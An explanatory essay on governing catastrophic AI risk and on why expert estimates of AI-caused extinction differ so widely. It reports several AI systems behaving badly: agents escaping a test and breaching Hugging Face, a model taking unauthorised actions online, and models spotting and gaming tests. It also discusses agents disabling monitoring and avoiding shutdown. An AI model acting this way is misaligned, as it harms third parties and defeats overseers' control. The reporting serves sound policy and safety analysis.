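The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act is binding, but the Code of Practice that explains how to comply is voluntary. The EU's AI Office published the Code on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Independent experts drafted it, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

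Companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must assess loss of control even if nobody has yet died from it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as a loop in which a company identifies a risk, estimates its likelihood and severity, and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds protections and repeats the assessment.

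Companies must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. They record their general approach in a Framework and show how they applied it to each model in a Model Report. The assessment has to consider a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave, as well as its capabilities, so a company can't rely only on showing that a model lacks the skill to escape.

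The Code's main weakness is that companies set their own risk limits. A company that accepts a 1% chance of some harm and one that accepts 0.1% can both complete the Code's process. A company can also meet its own limit by underestimating the likelihood of harm. The Code formally requires companies to take loss of control seriously, but how much it reduces the risk depends on how closely the AI Office examines their limits and estimates.

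California's law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including those from a model that gets around oversight inside the company. A company may therefore have to plan for an agent that disables its monitoring, even though it may not have to report such an incident.

### Measuring and grading the risk

The UK's AI Security Institute has no power to block a model. It tests models itself, so it relies less on companies' descriptions of them, but it needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release. Its findings support both sides of the dispute. Its staff co-wrote the paper that compared weak research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies, and the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet.

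In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute believes these results support OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical".

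The result is alarming, but the institute disclosed several limitations. It had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore can't show whether agents could keep control of a network while people tried to remove them, and Amodei's fear of a swarm taking over the internet depends on that ability. The test also didn't examine what the models would do unprompted, but it does support the institute's claim about what they can do.

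The institute also provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed to the February report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The writers had full discretion over the contents, and governments did not have to endorse them, so the report is an expert assessment rather than an official position.

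The report separates risks that have already caused documented harm from those that are more uncertain but could be severe, and it puts loss of control in the second group. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability, and treats deliberate misuse separately. It gives no single probability for loss of control, and leaves open whether progress will stall, continue at its current pace or accelerate sharply by 2030. It also warns that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

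*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, similarly concludes that today's systems have sometimes used a limited ability to undermine human control, but that this is evidence about individual capabilities and does not show that they could cause a full loss of control. Uuk and colleagues stress that their "weakly plausible" rating is not a finding that the risk is low, so an official who cited it as reassurance would be misreading it.

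Agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people wrote them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also helped lead the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter, whose cover lists him as a working-group chair (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Governments are therefore often hearing from the same small group of specialists, though this doesn't make the specialists' judgement wrong.

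### Do the laws target imaginary harms?

Critics have accused legislators of basing laws on science fiction. In 2024 eight of California's members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, now says the critics were wrong. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thinks regulation should come from the federal government, and wants a national institute to regulate reinforcement learning.

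Events have supported part of Wiener's case. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, a scenario many people had dismissed as fanciful. But no AI system has escaped its developer's control and killed 50 people. The harms that define a catastrophe in SB 53 are still speculative, which is hard to avoid in a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe.

How much this matters depends on what a law makes companies do because of the speculative harm. SB 53 mostly makes them write things down. A legislative committee called an earlier version a "light-touch approach" that prescribed no particular standards for companies' safety plans, according to the California State Assembly. The final law also requires officials to review its main definitions every year, which lowers the risk of locking in a mistaken idea of which models are dangerous. A ban on superintelligence would need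 much stronger evidence, because the loss would be enormous if the danger turned out to be small.

The complaint about smaller developers has little support in the text. The main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic information about it, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A start-up that adapts someone else's large model does not appear to count as a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

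The exemption makes SB 53 more likely to miss a dangerous small developer than to overburden a harmless one. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

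### Do officials act too late and trust too much?

Other critics think governments wait for something to go wrong and then believe what companies tell them. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, told Mission Local that Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a mistake because national security depends on planning for attacks before they happen.

The charge that governments acted too late is only partly fair. When the Hugging Face breach happened, SB 53 had been in force for six months and the EU Code was a year old. But Newsom's order, the House kill-switch bill and the federal instruction to notify victims all followed the breach. Winshell (2025) also reports, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that California legislators had weakened SB 53 under pressure from the industry.

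Their defenders call this a sensible response to an "evidence dilemma", in which rules that come too early may entrench bad policy and rules that come too late leave people exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and then checks their claims. This is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but it also makes the narrow reporting rule harder to defend, because a law meant to gather evidence did not require a report on the most informative incident of its first year. The paper itself says that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

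Governments trust AI companies more than they check them. California does not require the companies to hire outside auditors, though Newsom signed two laws in 2026 setting standards for such auditors. Illinois was the first state to require them, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

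OpenAI's terms limited even the best outside account of the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it handled the security failures. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, which could go further if investigators obtain the company's internal records.

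SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban would be hard to enforce. Anthropic, for example, claimed that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" when its private numbers gave 1.97. To enforce the ban against that claim, officials would first need to see those numbers. They would then have to show that the wording misled people about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its own framework, and that it was not a reasonable statement made in good faith.

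Large companies must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so officials may learn about risks that the public does not. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual report on critical safety incidents, with companies' names removed. If companies report only what the law requires, and officials keep reading the law as Snow did, the first report could accurately list no incidents, even though AI agents broke into Hugging Face during the year it covers.

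## Why do informed people give such different odds?

Well-informed people can discuss AI risk for weeks and still give odds that differ more than a hundredfold. In spring 2023, 22 forecasters and AI specialists did so for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. Half of them were worried about AI and half were sceptical. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics' median was 0.12%. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked.)

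### Different questions

Some public estimates differ because people are answering different questions. Hubinger's "more than 10%" refers to human extinction within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams, but thought such measures were 80% likely and would remove the risk completely, would put the overall risk at 14%.

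*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. His estimate covers more than extinction and includes catastrophes caused by people, organisations and states.

The size of the harm being forecast matters even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%.

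The same survey also covered a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. A journalist could therefore use one survey to report either that experts think an AI disaster is likely or that they think it is unlikely.

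*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 study of 272 experts, used a threshold between these two, giving more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of catastrophic harm. The experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing such harm within five years. But the financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five similar years would exceed $100 billion.

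### What AI researchers say

In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted the best-known survey of AI researchers, collecting answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One version of the extinction question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

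The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures. Half of them answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27.4% to produce a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The 5% figure is therefore the middle of a wide disagreement, and it dates from an earlier generation of models. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, repeated the survey in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

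*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from summer 2024 that seems to contradict these results. The survey asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, and 87% of their respondents thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

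Another 4% of answers were about alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. But a researcher could put extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey is good evidence that few researchers worry most about extinction, though it can't show how many give it a 5% chance.

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. The models are not independent experts, because they probably learned much of their answer from people's published estimates. They referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk warns that AI systems may give users the impression that people agree when they do not.

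### Wording, non-response and self-selection

In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers different versions of the extinction question. One version was about extinction or disempowerment from any AI-related cause, and the median answer was 5%. Another was only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, which includes it. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

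AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes another study that found a much larger effect. Researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to express the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who received the usual question. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily better. The result is still a reason not to read much into the difference between, say, 3% and 6%.

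Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, told Scientific American that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). A respondent who can't think of a mechanism may say 0%, while one who can think of several may say 30%.

Non-response could matter more than wording. About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, so of every 100 people contacted, only seven or eight are known to have put the risk at 5% or more. AI Impacts tried to prevent a bias towards worried people by paying respondents and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is good evidence that committed campaigners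 did not produce the result, though it can't show what the people who never answered would have said.

O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate. They invited 99,516 people and offered no payment. Of those invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and the researchers analysed responses from 4,260 (4.3%).

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows self-selection most clearly. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 audience members, 89 answered the same questions before and after. Even before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median.

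People who attend a talk with that title are unlikely to represent the public. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates further. After the talk, the median estimate rose to the 60–80% range.

### How small disagreements multiply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument for an AI catastrophe into six steps in a 2022 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and gave each step a probability on the assumption that the previous ones had happened. Multiplying them gives about 5% by 2070, although Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The table compares the original numbers with those of two imaginary readers who disagree only about the third, fourth and fifth steps:

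| Step | Carlsmith | More worried reader | Less worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that is highly capable and can plan strategically | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem worth using | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 85% | 32.5% |
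| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six steps** | **5.1%** | **20.6%** | **0.6%** |

The two readers' final figures differ by a factor of 32, although their estimates for any single step differ by at most a factor of 3.5. Both accept that capable AI is coming and that companies will want to use it, so a debate about whether AI is "real" or "hype" would not address any of their disagreements.

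People's views on these questions tend to go together, so their disagreements often add up. If the disagreements went in different directions, they would partly cancel out. For example, a reader who was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment but more optimistic about people regaining control could end up close to 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect a drive for self-preservation and to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

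Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument can give an estimate that is too low or too high. Someone who won't give any step more than 90% will get at most 35% for an argument with ten steps, even if every step is nearly certain. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate may be too high if people forget that an early disaster would change what happens next. If misaligned systems had already done enormous damage, governments might react strongly enough to make the fifth step much less likely.

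### Two groups that would not converge

The 2023 project tried to find out which steps divide people. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists, and the worried group of specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptical group's median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention.

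Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

They disagreed about what would happen after that. The worried participants expected AI to far surpass human abilities sooner, and thought it more likely to develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The sceptics thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and had more confidence in society's response. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

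The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the original gap was therefore about when something terrible would happen and whether it would be as bad as extinction. The project also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a future in which people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control would not have counted.

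The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who were more willing to learn from demonstrations than from theory, and a negative one would reassure the other group. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

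In the institute's example, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% before learning the answer to a fairly informative question. A positive answer would raise the estimate to 3.4%, and a negative one would lower it to 0.4%. A convincing demonstration that AI can avoid shutdown could therefore more than triple a sceptic's estimate and still leave it far below 20%.

A larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants, had a similar result. By the end, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, while specialists gave 12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

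### Testing the explanations

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety arguments. Only 21% of the sample knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

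But knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking that people overstate the risk, so differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a safety fellowship programme.

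Field also gave each participant one of four texts to read, including an ordinary news article for comparison. None clearly changed people's views. At Harvard, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates after the talk, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This suggests that the arguments can persuade people when they first hear them, but the study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study.

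The 2023 project is harder to reconcile with the idea that sceptics haven't heard the case for worrying about AI. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group, and barely changed their odds.

The sceptics tended to argue that rapid extinction is unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from a different historical comparison: on most continents, many large mammals died out when humans arrived. Both comparisons omit something important, since no machine could do research for itself during that history of slow change, and the mammals did not design humans as humans design AI.

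This explanation fits what participants said, but nobody has tested whether the comparison produces the estimate or merely justifies it. Researchers could randomly assign people to begin with one comparison or the other. If the two groups then gave similar estimates, the comparisons would mostly be justifications.

**Trust in extrapolation.** The worried participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting. The 2022 tournament offers a partial test, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that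 happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%.

Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the specialists. Extending existing trends gave better predictions than the typical individual forecaster did. These results are a good reason to distrust the sceptics' caution about the pace of AI, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the risk of human extinction can't be extrapolated from maths scores. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, and their accuracy across all the questions was nearly the same.

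**Professional incentives.** Field asked participants how strongly they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. People's jobs may have shaped their opinions, or their opinions may have shaped their choice of job. In the much larger 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that the median estimate of extinction risk was at least 5% among both academic and industry researchers, so working for a company probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

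People's estimates may depend more on their colleagues than on their salaries. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views can be reasonable, since a trusted colleague who changes position may have learned something. It also means a community's estimates can move together without each person examining the evidence.

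**People read the same evidence differently.** Coxon sees the Hugging Face breach as a warning shot, while LeCun sees a badly designed test. Suppose one person starts at 20% and another at 1%, and both think the breach was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The first should move to about 43% and the second to about 3%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, but the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 40. If the second person instead thinks a leaky test environment would have produced the breach in either world, they should stay at 1%.

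DeepMind's shutdown experiment reassured a member of its team but not a critic, although both accepted the results. Evidence brings people's estimates closer together only if they agree in advance on what each result would mean.

Different expectations about what happens after powerful AI arrives are the best-supported explanation, because the 2023 project measured them directly. Those expectations may come from the historical comparisons people draw and how much they trust long arguments. Familiarity and incentives probably contribute, but there is only weak evidence that either is the main cause.

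### Do the numbers mean anything?

Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote RAND's study of extinction, says these figures are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction (*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so their track records give us little reason to prefer either the sceptics' figures or the worried group's.

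The essay in Breakthrough Journal is also sceptical of p(doom) and argues that people should examine the paths to catastrophe and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" figures. It challenges the RAND study for ruling out nuclear extinction for lack of warheads, since an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to ruin the climate could presumably make more. Which routes to extinction look possible therefore depends on what people assume the AI could build.

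Carlsmith's method partly answers this objection because it shows which assumptions matter. Readers who reject the 5% estimate can say which step they would change. But the method doesn't make the individual probabilities easier to test, so it is a better reply to the essay than to Vermeer.

AI Impacts replies that people who make policy can't avoid guessing about the future, because a decision to rush a technology or regulate it already depends on such a guess. Suppose that a safety rule would cost 0.1% as much as a catastrophe and remove a tenth of the risk. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%:

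Break-even risk = 0.1% / 10% = 1%

A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if it refuses to name a figure. But it might also have other reasons for rejecting the rule, such as doubting that the rule would work, so its decision doesn't always reveal what it thinks the risk is.

This reply doesn't require precise numbers. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support the rule, while someone at 0.12% should oppose it. A long pause that did 5% as much harm as a catastrophe and halved the risk would break even at 10%, so the person at 5% would oppose that policy. So whether a disagreement about p(doom) matters depends on the policy. Several sceptics in the 2023 project thought even their own figures were worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response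 as a 25% chance.

Vermeer is right that these numbers lack the evidence that usually supports a forecast, but that makes them uncertain rather than meaningless. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while outsiders hear a risk that would ground an aeroplane. An airline's estimate would rest on thousands of flights, so one more safe landing would hardly change it, whereas a single good experiment could greatly change a 10% estimate that comes mostly from ignorance. Forecasters could show which kind of estimate theirs is by also saying what it would be if, for example, METR found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and what it would be if METR did not.
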